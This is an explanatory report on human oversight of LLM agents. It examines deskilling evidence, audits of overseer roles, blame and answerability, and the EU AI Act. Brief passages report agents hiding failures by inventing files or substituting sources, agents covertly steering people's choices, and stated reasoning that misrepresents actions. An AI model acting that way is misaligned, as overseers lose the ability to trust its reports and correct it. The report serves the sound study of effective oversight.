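Poor oversight could also affect the agents, because developers may use approvals and ratings to train or evaluate the next version of a system. A tired officer may approve a doubtful plan that an alert one would not, because the explanation sounds confident. If training treats that approval as success, it can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Officers are then less likely to review plans carefully, which makes the next round of approvals even less informative.

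Suppose the officer approves every harmless request and, when alert, 20% of harmful ones. The two approval rates then differ by 80 percentage points. If fatigue raises the 20% to 80%, the difference shrinks to 20 points. The approvals still favour harmless requests, but only a quarter as strongly, so any preference the officer has for pleasant wording matters relatively more.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. They cite evidence for parts of it, including research in which users preferred models that flattered them, but no experiment that follows the whole loop. The loop also depends on someone training a model on the approvals. The city's stored rules don't retrain the model, though the model's supplier might use the officer's clicks to do so.

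They raise a related concern about concealment. In research they cite, agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting sources. An agent that could predict what an overseer was unlikely to inspect might hide its failures there.

### Measured loss, reported loss and inference

The strongest evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after it (648 examinations).

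The two groups of patients differed in age and sex, but the decline remained after adjustment for both. It could still reflect the season, other differences between patients or some other change at the centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study.

A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

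| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12, so a small loss remains possible. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, although the two studies counted different things. The results for the inexperienced doctors are less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

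In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study had only six participants.

Experiments on learning have also had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In a trial with 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. People in the second trial gained most when they asked for explanations, and those who had the AI write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. But they chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the people in each group. Both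 trials measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

The evidence from everyday work is mostly self-reported. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 cancer-care staff who used AI to plan radiation treatment. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. Planning became 15% faster, but one senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at planning by hand.

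The researchers observed some of the evidence directly. One planner who used to prepare three or four candidate plans often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. In an informal exercise with only a couple of planners, the researchers asked them to work without AI, and they took longer than they used to. Attention didn't decline uniformly, since experienced staff became more watchful when a case was complex or rare.

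*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is closer to the housing system because its participants supervised LLM agents. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from their own company. The developers rarely watched agents in real time. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and some took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because the code was, in effect, someone else's.

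These interviews show that the developers were distant from the work, but not that they had lost ability. They may also have had a good reason to watch less, since they put more effort into planning and split large jobs into small tasks that were easy to check afterwards. One developer still read every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a brain-recording study by Kosmyna and colleagues. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), 54 people wrote essays, and those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and poorer recall of their own writing. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people remained for the last session, when participants who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. In a 2026 comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues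 argue for a more conservative reading. Even a firm result about brain connectivity during essay writing would be indirect evidence about how well people catch an agent's mistakes.

None of these studies measured people's ability to supervise before and after months of overseeing LLM agents. It is reasonable to infer from Bainbridge's argument and related work that overseeing agents erodes the skill it requires, but nobody has demonstrated this for a job like the housing officer's.

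### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge the pages it returns, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The difference between pages and actions is real, but their evidence that the harm is already happening comes from self-reports and the essay study. The Norwegian trial gives their critics better evidence than before, at least for one medical task.

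Better tools and explanations can solve only part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several such tools, but a person needs attention and knowledge to use an explanation, and the explanation may be wrong. The tools also don't shorten an officer's shift or teach the officer how heating repairs work.

The third objection is that aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown such alignment to be achievable, that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now, and that users' needs can conflict. Training on people's preferences won't remove the need for oversight if the raters no longer notice mistakes.

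This answers the claim that agents will need no checking, but it is a weaker reply to the more modest claim that software could do more of the checking. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks before human review. But Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working, and the same question applies to an automated reviewer.

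### An audit for each role

Without settling this debate, the city can test whether its staff still perform their roles, using a different test for each role.

| Role | Test | Sign that the role has become nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback source | Compare later outputs with and without the person's corrections | The outputs are equally good or bad either way |
| Control point | Record refusals and response times, and include requests the person ought to refuse | The person approves those requests, or answers before anyone could have read them |
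| Validator | Plant known errors in finished work | The person misses most of them, or misses more each quarter |
| Co-author | Ask the person to defend one conclusion and rebuild another without the system | The person can repeat the conclusion but can't say what would change it |

No study has tested this set of checks as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues propose response times, refusal patterns and planted errors as measures of oversight. The comparison of outputs and the rebuilding exercise extend the tests for feedback and co-authorship described earlier.

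To check the feedback source role, the city could have two copies of the agents file 40 new complaints that the caseworker's past corrections should affect, one copy with the stored corrections and one without. If the first gets 34 right and the second 22, the corrections still help. If both get 34 right, the agents may have improved enough to need no corrections on these points, and the caseworker could focus on others. If both get 22 right, the agents are probably not using the corrections.

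### Why a low refusal rate proves nothing

An officer who refuses 1% of requests may be careless, or the agents may be making good requests. In this invented case, three officers each answer 1,000 requests and refuse 10.

| | Harmful requests | Harmful ones refused | Harmless ones refused | Harmful ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert officer, good agents | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Inattentive officer, poor agents | 50 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
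| Officer who refuses every hundredth request unread | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All three have the same refusal rate, but the first catches 90% of harmful requests, the second 10% and the third none. A falling refusal rate is just as ambiguous, because the officer may have stopped reading.

Review times add some information. An officer who approves a heating record in two seconds can't have opened the contractor's confirmation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether people spend longer on more complex actions. But practice also makes people faster, and a slow review may only mean that the officer was interrupted.

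To find out how many harmful requests the officer catches, the city can insert test requests that can't run even if approved, as Anthropic did. One test might be a request to close a heating complaint when the tenant has just reported that the radiators are still cold. The city should mix these tests with ordinary work at different times of day, because the officer may catch more at some hours than at others.

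### Planted errors and unaided work

To check that the validator is still catching errors, the city could change 20 labels or quotations in each draft report and remove a few complaints, since omissions are hard to notice. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of threats into baggage X-rays. Someone other than the analyst must keep a list of the changes and reverse them all before the report goes out.

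A small test gives only a rough estimate of the analyst's catch rate. If the analyst catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A drop to 12 the next quarter might be chance, so the city should look for a pattern over several quarters. It should also count how many correct labels the analyst flags, because anyone could catch every planted error by flagging every label.

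Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The analyst should therefore know that the city plants errors and see a list of them after each test. Otherwise, the analyst might blame the agents for mistakes they didn't make.

Co-authors have to be tested without the system, because a person with a weak understanding may still produce a good report with its help. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work after learning very different amounts. Yao's data on 10,419 programmers suggest that testing them without AI helps to distinguish such cases, although Yao had to infer AI use from patterns in their activity.

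*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gives a more direct example. Immediately after a programming session, 85% of the students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who used it. The students with AI also spent about half as long on one task, which may explain part of the gap.

A colleague could test the researcher by removing one finding from the housing report, providing 50 raw complaints and asking the researcher to work out what the report should conclude from them. Recalling a sentence from the report would be too easy a test. The researcher's conclusion can differ from the original, since several ways of grouping the complaints may be reasonable, but the researcher should be able to explain any difference and name evidence that would change the conclusion.

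These tests are also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may aim for a good score instead of good oversight. An officer judged on refusals could refuse harmless requests more often. In the hospital Ehsan and colleagues describe, clinicians could see logs of who changed a treatment plan and why, but management could not. The city could likewise let staff see their own results and give managers only totals, as long as a very low catch rate still leads to action.

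### How well the remedies work

Deliberate friction makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. The best-supported version has them record their own judgment first, which reduced overreliance in the experiment Jarmak cites. That experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts for months.

Extra steps can become routine. Factories made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her argument to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. An officer who must type a reason for every approval may soon paste the same sentence each time. The city should require written reasons only for a few consequential decisions and read some of what officers write.

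Rotation and breaks address fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues support both with research on vigilance and automated systems published between 1996 and 2015, before LLM agents existed. The principle probably still applies, but the best shift length is unknown. A drawback of rotation is that an officer who has just arrived doesn't know what the agents have been doing. The operators Bainbridge described needed up to half an hour to catch up, so the city should allow time for a handover.

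Practising without the system is the obvious way to maintain skill. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift. One of the cancer-care staff made at least one plan a week without AI, and another had colleagues bet a coffee on what the AI would propose. Ehsan and colleagues describe these habits as helpful but didn't compare the skills of people who practised with those of people who didn't.

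After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it, yet they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than before. If AI did cause the decline, regular unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that no study outside the classroom has traced which practices prevent this kind of loss. Unaided practice is still worthwhile for the city because having the researcher label 100 complaints alone each quarter will reveal a decline even if it doesn't prevent one.

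How people use the agents day to day may matter as much as scheduled practice. The learning trials suggest asking for explanations or hints before a finished answer. The housing researcher could ask the agents for complaints that contradict a theme, then personally revise the theme.

Of the ways to keep people attentive, better summaries have the weakest support. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in tests that a clearer interface can speed up checking without helping people catch more errors. Bainbridge was also concerned that operators may learn less about a process if a display presents information so well that they don't have to think about it. Summaries also depend on what the agents reveal. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and an agent that solved problems without visible reasoning would leave even less to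 summarise.

The remedy should depend on what the audit finds. If the officer catches most test requests in the morning and few in the afternoon, shorter shifts or fewer requests may help. If the officer misses them all day, the cause is more likely to be missing evidence or knowledge, which breaks won't fix. If the catch rate stays low after the city has tried to fix both problems, the officer isn't working as a control point, and the city should have software block those actions or stop letting the agents take them. Bainbridge advised relying on automatic protection for failures too fast for any operator to handle, and not building the plant if such protection was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

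## Who can answer for the result under each role

Even if the audit shows that the officer misses most harmful requests, the officer's name is still on every approval. If a wrongly closed complaint leaves a tenant without heating, the council will use the log to trace the approval to the officer. Whether it is fair to hold the officer responsible depends on what they knew, what they could have done, and what job they had agreed to do.

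### Three conditions for responsibility

Philosophers disagree about what moral responsibility is, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts require that a person had some control over the outcome, could consider the likely consequences, and was free to choose. For someone working with agents, the practical questions are whether they could have changed the outcome, knew enough, and had accepted the task.

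Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer doesn't need perfect knowledge, but must know that a risk exists and which action would reduce it. The overseer must also have real power to act. They call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option", along with a working button that nobody takes notice of. They add that overseers need enough self-control to choose an action and carry it through, which people lack when they are badly short of sleep or the job is too dull to hold anyone's attention.

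Acceptance is a stricter test than freedom to choose. An officer who took a job answering tenants' letters and later found hundreds of approval requests in the queue has not clearly accepted the task of supervising agents. Baum and colleagues would object that some duties come with a role and need no separate agreement, such as a driver's duty to guard against collisions. But few people understand supervising agents in the way that everyone roughly understands driving. The city should therefore write the duties down and let staff say which ones they can't meet.

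Several people can meet the conditions at once. If the officer and the head of housing both knew about a fault and could have prevented the harm, both are responsible under Sterz and colleagues' account.

There may also be nobody who clearly meets them. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak investigation of early reports all played a part, so it is hard to blame any one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose.

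### What each role can answer for

A person acting as a feedback source usually knows enough to answer for their own comments but can't control what the agents do with them. A person acting as a control point has power over one action, but their knowledge depends on what the request shows, and their power depends on when the request arrives. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible is notifying the person, who can no longer control the action.

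A validator can reject the whole result, but may not know what the agents left out. A co-author who actually chose the questions and categories can meet all three conditions for them. In every role, acceptance depends on whether the employer explained the job and gave the person a real chance to object.

| Role | What the person can answer for | What remains with the employer or developer | Record needed |
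|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback source | Whether their comments were accurate and clear | Employer: checking that the comments had an effect, and deciding what to release. Developer: storing and applying the comments as promised | The comment, and the output before and after it |
| Control point | Allowing or refusing an action, given what the request showed | Employer: the number of requests, the time allowed and the agents' permissions. Developer: accurate requests and a block that works | The request as it appeared, the answer, the time taken and the outcome |
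| Validator | Accepting the result against the agreed standard | Employer: the standard, the deadline and the size of the sample. Developer: working links to the evidence | The standard, the items checked, any objections and who overruled them |
| Co-author | The questions, categories and conclusions they chose | Employer: choosing a competent person and deciding to publish. Developer: showing the rules that the software applies | The alternatives considered, who chose between them and why |

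*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends recording who acted on an AI system's output, who could have overruled it, and what happened. A log of approvals can leave out people who could have overruled a decision, because it lists only the person who clicked. For example, in a housing department, it would list the officer who approved a decision but not the head of housing, who set the officer's workload.

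The system should capture these records as events happen. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns against relying on an agent's own later account of its behaviour. It would also place responsibility entirely on the people who configure the agents, which goes too far for the housing system. An officer who closes a complaint after reading that the radiators are still cold has made a mistake that the configuration doesn't explain.

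### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains that in a moral crumple zone the nearest person absorbs the blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators believed, because of a misleading reading, that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a clogging problem that helped start the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made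 the accident worse, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operators' errors and leaves out those of designers and managers.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly to a stall. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

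Elish shows how the rules for certifying autopilots steer blame towards pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if a pilot who has been watching a screen for hours can do little in that time. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed. The city would create the same problem if its contract with the supplier treated the agents as working correctly whenever they had requested approval.

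Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. Elish expects blame to settle on operators mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident, especially if it seemed they could have prevented it. Newspapers blamed the computer for the Therac-25 overdoses in reports that appeared nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

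Her evidence comes from accident reports and press coverage, so it can't show how often this happens. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures a related problem in an experiment where 199 people in the United States acted as jurors and divided the fault for harms involving generative AI. Of those who passed an attention check in both of their cases, 36% gave some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The participants then learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and they divided the fault again among the company that deployed the system, its user and the victim.

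In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of going entirely to the company. Part of this shift is expected, since spreading the AI's share in proportion raises everyone's percentage. But in 26 of 95 verdicts, the user or victim received more blame than a proportional split would give. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then changed this to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user.

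Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because no group repeated the task with the AI still available to blame. The users in these cases had prompted an AI system but were not staff employed to supervise one. Still, the result suggests that people can blame the person harmed as well as the nearest operator. In the housing case, that could mean telling a tenant without heating that the complaint should have been clearer.

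The person at the control point is the most likely to become a moral crumple zone. They act immediately before the harm, the log records their name, and an approval button makes it look as though they could have prevented it. A validator faces a similar risk as the last person to sign the report. A feedback source is less exposed because nobody asked them to approve the outcome. Real influence over the result partly protects co-authors, but someone who is a co-author in name only may have to defend an entire analysis that they didn't shape.

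### Feeling responsible without having control

People's sense of responsibility is also a poor guide to how much control they had. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 274 people who each watched ten short videos of a delivery drone. In every video an alarm sounded, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

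In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so people without a choice did not hold the developer more responsible, even though they felt less responsible themselves.

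The group restricted to one action chose correctly more often than the others, but the groups with two or four actions did no better than the group with all six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove unsuitable options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

The tenth flight makes this conclusion less reassuring. Nobody could have saved the drone, yet people with two useless options felt more responsible than people with one. The appearance of a choice may have been enough to make them feel that way. Alternatively, they may have caused more crashes in the earlier flights and been thinking of those too. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this effect by offering pseudo-choices.

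The experiment was a simulation in which nobody could be hurt, and the participants were not trained overseers. It measured how responsible people felt rather than how responsible they were, and it didn't cover the organisation that employed them. Even so, the city shouldn't treat an officer's willingness to accept blame as evidence that the officer had control. An officer given two buttons marked "approve" and "refuse" might feel responsible even if the request left out everything they needed to know.

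### Answerability and blame

The three conditions help decide whether someone deserves blame, but a tenant may be owed an explanation even if nobody is to blame. Baum and colleagues call this duty to explain "answerability" and connect it to oversight that begins before the agents act.

The research group head who sets her agent's rules beforehand and inspects its work afterwards is practising what is called anticipatory oversight. Her rules are part of an agenda that also sets out the agent's purposes and the considerations it should weigh. She can see some harms only when she inspects the work. For example, her agent might decline a series of meetings and leave a student without supervision. A gate might not have prevented this, because each refusal could have looked reasonable by itself.

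The student can then ask the head for an explanation. She might justify the pattern by showing that other commitments rightly came first. She might offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda was inadequate but explaining why she couldn't reasonably have known. She could also reply that the harm fell outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these replies applies, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

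Baum and colleagues call this answerability "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault. The philosopher Shoemaker holds that people can't answer for harm they had no opportunity to foresee and avoid, but Baum and colleagues think an earlier chance to take precautions is enough. Their argument justifies demanding an explanation from a head of housing who sets the agents' rules, but not from an officer who had no say in those rules.

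The tenant also has a right to an answer even if the city can't reconstruct the agents' reasoning. In that case, the head would still have to explain why the city used software whose decisions it couldn't examine.

If the agents ignored a clear rule in the agenda, the supplier also has to explain why the software didn't enforce it. Baum and colleagues argue that one person's greater responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. The head and the supplier can therefore each be fully answerable for the same harm. Who must pay compensation is a separate question.

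Baum and colleagues' account covers one person supervising agents, and they say that extending it to institutions or to several people in charge needs further work. The city's housing department is an institution with several people in charge, so the account fits the head's personal duties better than those of the department as a whole. Following it would also take a lot of the head's time. Baum and colleagues admit that written agendas and scheduled inspections could become "oversight theatre", where the documents are all in order but nobody has real control. If a high-risk system can't support proper oversight, they would postpone using it.

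### Unowned judgment

A department may have a head who answers for everything and still make judgments that nobody there can defend. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that institutions miss this problem because they ask whether someone used AI, whether they disclosed it, and whether hidden use can be detected. The more serious problem is unowned judgment, where AI has shaped an evaluation, claim or decision that no person or institution is prepared to defend.

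Disclosing AI use doesn't show whether someone can answer for the result, because "I used AI" can truthfully describe very different behaviour. One peer reviewer might use AI to improve the wording of a review they worked out themselves. Another might submit a model's objections without being able to judge whether they are right, and so give up the judgment that the journal or conference asked for.

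Tools that trace contributions give more detail, but they record where an idea came from, not whether anyone has adopted it. A reviewer may take an objection from a model, check it against the paper and come to agree with it. A trace would attribute the objection to the model even though the reviewer can now defend it. A trace is also not enough to decide whether the model's contribution was acceptable, whether the reviewer deserves less credit, or who must correct a mistake.

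Ye describes two opposite failures. In peer review, someone can be formally responsible for a judgment they don't understand. In creative work, someone can understand and stand behind the work but lose credit for admitting that AI helped. Ye's example of the second failure comes from interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms. Journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise, translate and edit, but were often reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy or careless. Because journalists hid their methods, the newsrooms couldn't agree on which uses were acceptable. Ye calls this a "dark forest of effort".

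Closer monitoring might expose the reviewer who can't explain an objection, but it would also give the careful journalist more reason to use a private tool that leaves no record.

Ye proposes that people disclose what the AI did, such as editing sentences, suggesting alternatives or recommending a decision. Institutions should identify the judgments that matter most and make a person answerable for each one. That person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. Ye also proposes that people be able to disclose their use of AI without automatically losing credit, and that there be a procedure for correcting work that turns out to be wrong.

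For peer review, the judgments that need an owner might include a paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation. For the housing report, the city could name a person for each of these:

- what counts as damp
- whether a complaint can have more than one theme
- which themes appear in the report
- whether the report is ready for the council

This doesn't require a record of every prompt. But Ye's position paper is built on two illustrative cases, and no one has tested whether such a list improves the work.

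### When a sign-off becomes a formality

People could sign for these judgments as carelessly as they approve an agent's requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that if approvals are only a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the organisation's policy states. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have chosen the same option anyway, but a signature would have made each choice look like an independent human decision.

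Naming an owner could even make the judgment worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that feeling accountable may make overseers more attentive, but that those who must report every override may stop overriding the system. The named person would also be easy to blame, which can create a moral crumple zone.

A defender of Ye's proposal can reply that the owner must be able to explain the judgment as well as sign for it, and that a colleague can check this by asking. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) similarly argues that when a decision requires a human sign-off, naming someone is not enough unless that person can exercise control. The city should therefore let an owner refuse to sign, and refusing should take no more paperwork than agreeing.

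The city's audit can also show whether reviewers actually check the work before signing off. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommend similar checks, including measuring response times and planting flaws to see whether reviewers catch them.

This reply is convincing only if people own a small number of judgments. A colleague can question the owners of four judgments about the housing report before it goes to the council, but nobody can question an officer about 300 approvals a day. Having the officer declare ownership of each approval would only add more clicks.

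### One error in the housing report

Suppose the report lists 90 tenants as having complained about damp, when 140 did. The agents gave each complaint one theme, based on the first problem it mentioned, so they filed 50 complaints that mentioned a noisy bathroom fan and then wet walls under "noise". The council relied on the report and postponed repairs for damp. One of the 50 tenants now asks who is responsible.

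The head of housing must answer to the tenant whatever roles the staff had, because the head set up the system and presented its report to the council. What anyone else must answer for depends on their role.

**The caseworker as feedback source.** Months earlier, the caseworker had correctly told the agents that such complaints were about damp. The caseworker can answer for that correction but had no power over the final count. The city must explain why nobody checked whether the correction had worked, and the supplier may have to explain why the agents didn't apply it. If the caseworker had wrongly told the agents to file every fan complaint under noise, the caseworker would have to answer for that advice, but someone else would still have to answer for releasing the report without checking it.

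As a control point, the officer approved replies and changes to records but never saw the report's count, and so is not answerable for it. The same misfiling could cause a different problem if the agents asked to close the tenant's complaint because a contractor had replaced the fan. The officer would have no reason to refuse a request that said only "noise complaint, fan replaced", but should explain approving one that also quoted the sentence about wet walls.

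**The analyst as validator.** The report had 50 wrong labels out of 1,000, an error rate of 5%, when the standard allowed 2%. An analyst who had the original complaints, enough time and the authority to reject the report must explain why they accepted it. But if the standard didn't say how to label a complaint about a noisy fan in a damp room, whoever wrote the standard has more to explain. Whoever set the deadline also has more to explain if the report arrived the evening before the council meeting.

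**The researcher as co-author.** A researcher who chose the rule of one theme per complaint must defend the rule itself. They might say it kept the table simple, but would then have to explain why nobody looked at what the rule hid. If the agents introduced the rule, the researcher can still answer for not asking how the agents counted, because choosing the categories was the researcher's job. If the software gave no sign of the rule, the researcher has a better excuse and the supplier has more to explain.

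Several of these people may owe an explanation at the same time. The tenant owes none for mentioning the fan before the wet walls.

### Does co-authorship strengthen accountability?

A real co-author can give the council the fullest explanation of a theme. A researcher who compared several groupings of the complaints can say why they chose one, while a validator may only be able to confirm that the complaints fit the theme. The researcher meets all three conditions: they knew the material, could have changed the categories and took on the task of choosing them.

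However, working closely with agents can make it hard to tell whose judgment is whose. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) call this "contribution dissolution" in *Nobody Did This*, a proposal for a research workshop. If an idea develops during a conversation with an agent, there may never have been a clear boundary between the two contributions to record. A person may have prompted, reviewed and accepted every paragraph without being able to defend the argument. The proposal cites research by Zindulka and colleagues in which people often forgot whether they or the AI had produced something, especially when only some steps involved AI.

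The workshop plan included an exercise in which groups would receive a finished report, its drafts and a full log of the agents' work. They would then try to decide who came up with the central framing and who should be accountable if the main claim was wrong. The organisers wrote in advance that groups would find no definitive answers in the log, so the exercise illustrates their argument but doesn't test it.

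Their argument is a serious problem for giving credit, which depends on who contributed what, but less so for accountability, because the city can still ask who is prepared to defend a theme today. A researcher who can defend a theme without the system's help is accountable for that judgment, even if an agent suggested it.

The greater danger is that researchers may think they have examined an idea because they helped to write it down. Someone who misremembers an agent's counting rule as their own may defend it confidently without having checked it. A validator at least knows that the work is not their own. Co-authorship therefore makes researchers more accountable for judgments they can reconstruct without the agents, but makes it less clear who is accountable for judgments they only picked up from them.

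The city can find out which are which by questioning the researcher before the report goes to the council. If several people wrote the analysis, each important judgment also needs one named owner. Otherwise, each person may assume someone else checked the rule that moved 50 damp complaints into "noise".

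## What law and publishing rules require of the person

A council deciding whom to hold responsible also has to consider what the law requires of the people around an AI system. European law mostly regulates people who act as control points and validators, while publishing rules apply to authors.

### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. Some of these are part of regulated products (Annex I), and the rest have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who may receive public benefits. Sorting housing complaints is probably not on the list. If the city let the same agents decide which tenants qualify for housing benefit, that use would be on it.

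Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In a housing-benefit system, the requirements might look like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the agents often misread payslips, and notice when refusals suddenly double |
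| Stay aware of automation bias | Know how often colleagues have accepted wrong recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a risk score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of fraud |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grant a benefit that the agents would refuse |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts safely | Stop the agents without losing half-processed claims |

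These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less than a complex one. The last two describe a control point, although someone who reverses a finished decision is closer to a validator. The stop button is a switch in Baum and Laux's sense. Article 14 requires a gate only for systems that use features such as faces to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The article does not give the overseer a role in choosing the questions or categories.

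Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

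The reviewer with 96 seconds per proposal arguably lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no maximum workload. A city could give officers a training course and a stop button, assign each 300 cases a day, and still claim to comply. An inspector who disagreed would have to base the argument on the words "support" and "effectively".

Neither article places its duty on the overseer personally. If an officer misses a wrong refusal, the authorities can ask whether the provider built a usable screen and whether the city chose a suitable person and trained them properly. That gives some protection against moral crumple zones, although it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the officer.

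### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed that date. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending act is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to another law firm's article, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include Articles 14 and 26. The date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog.

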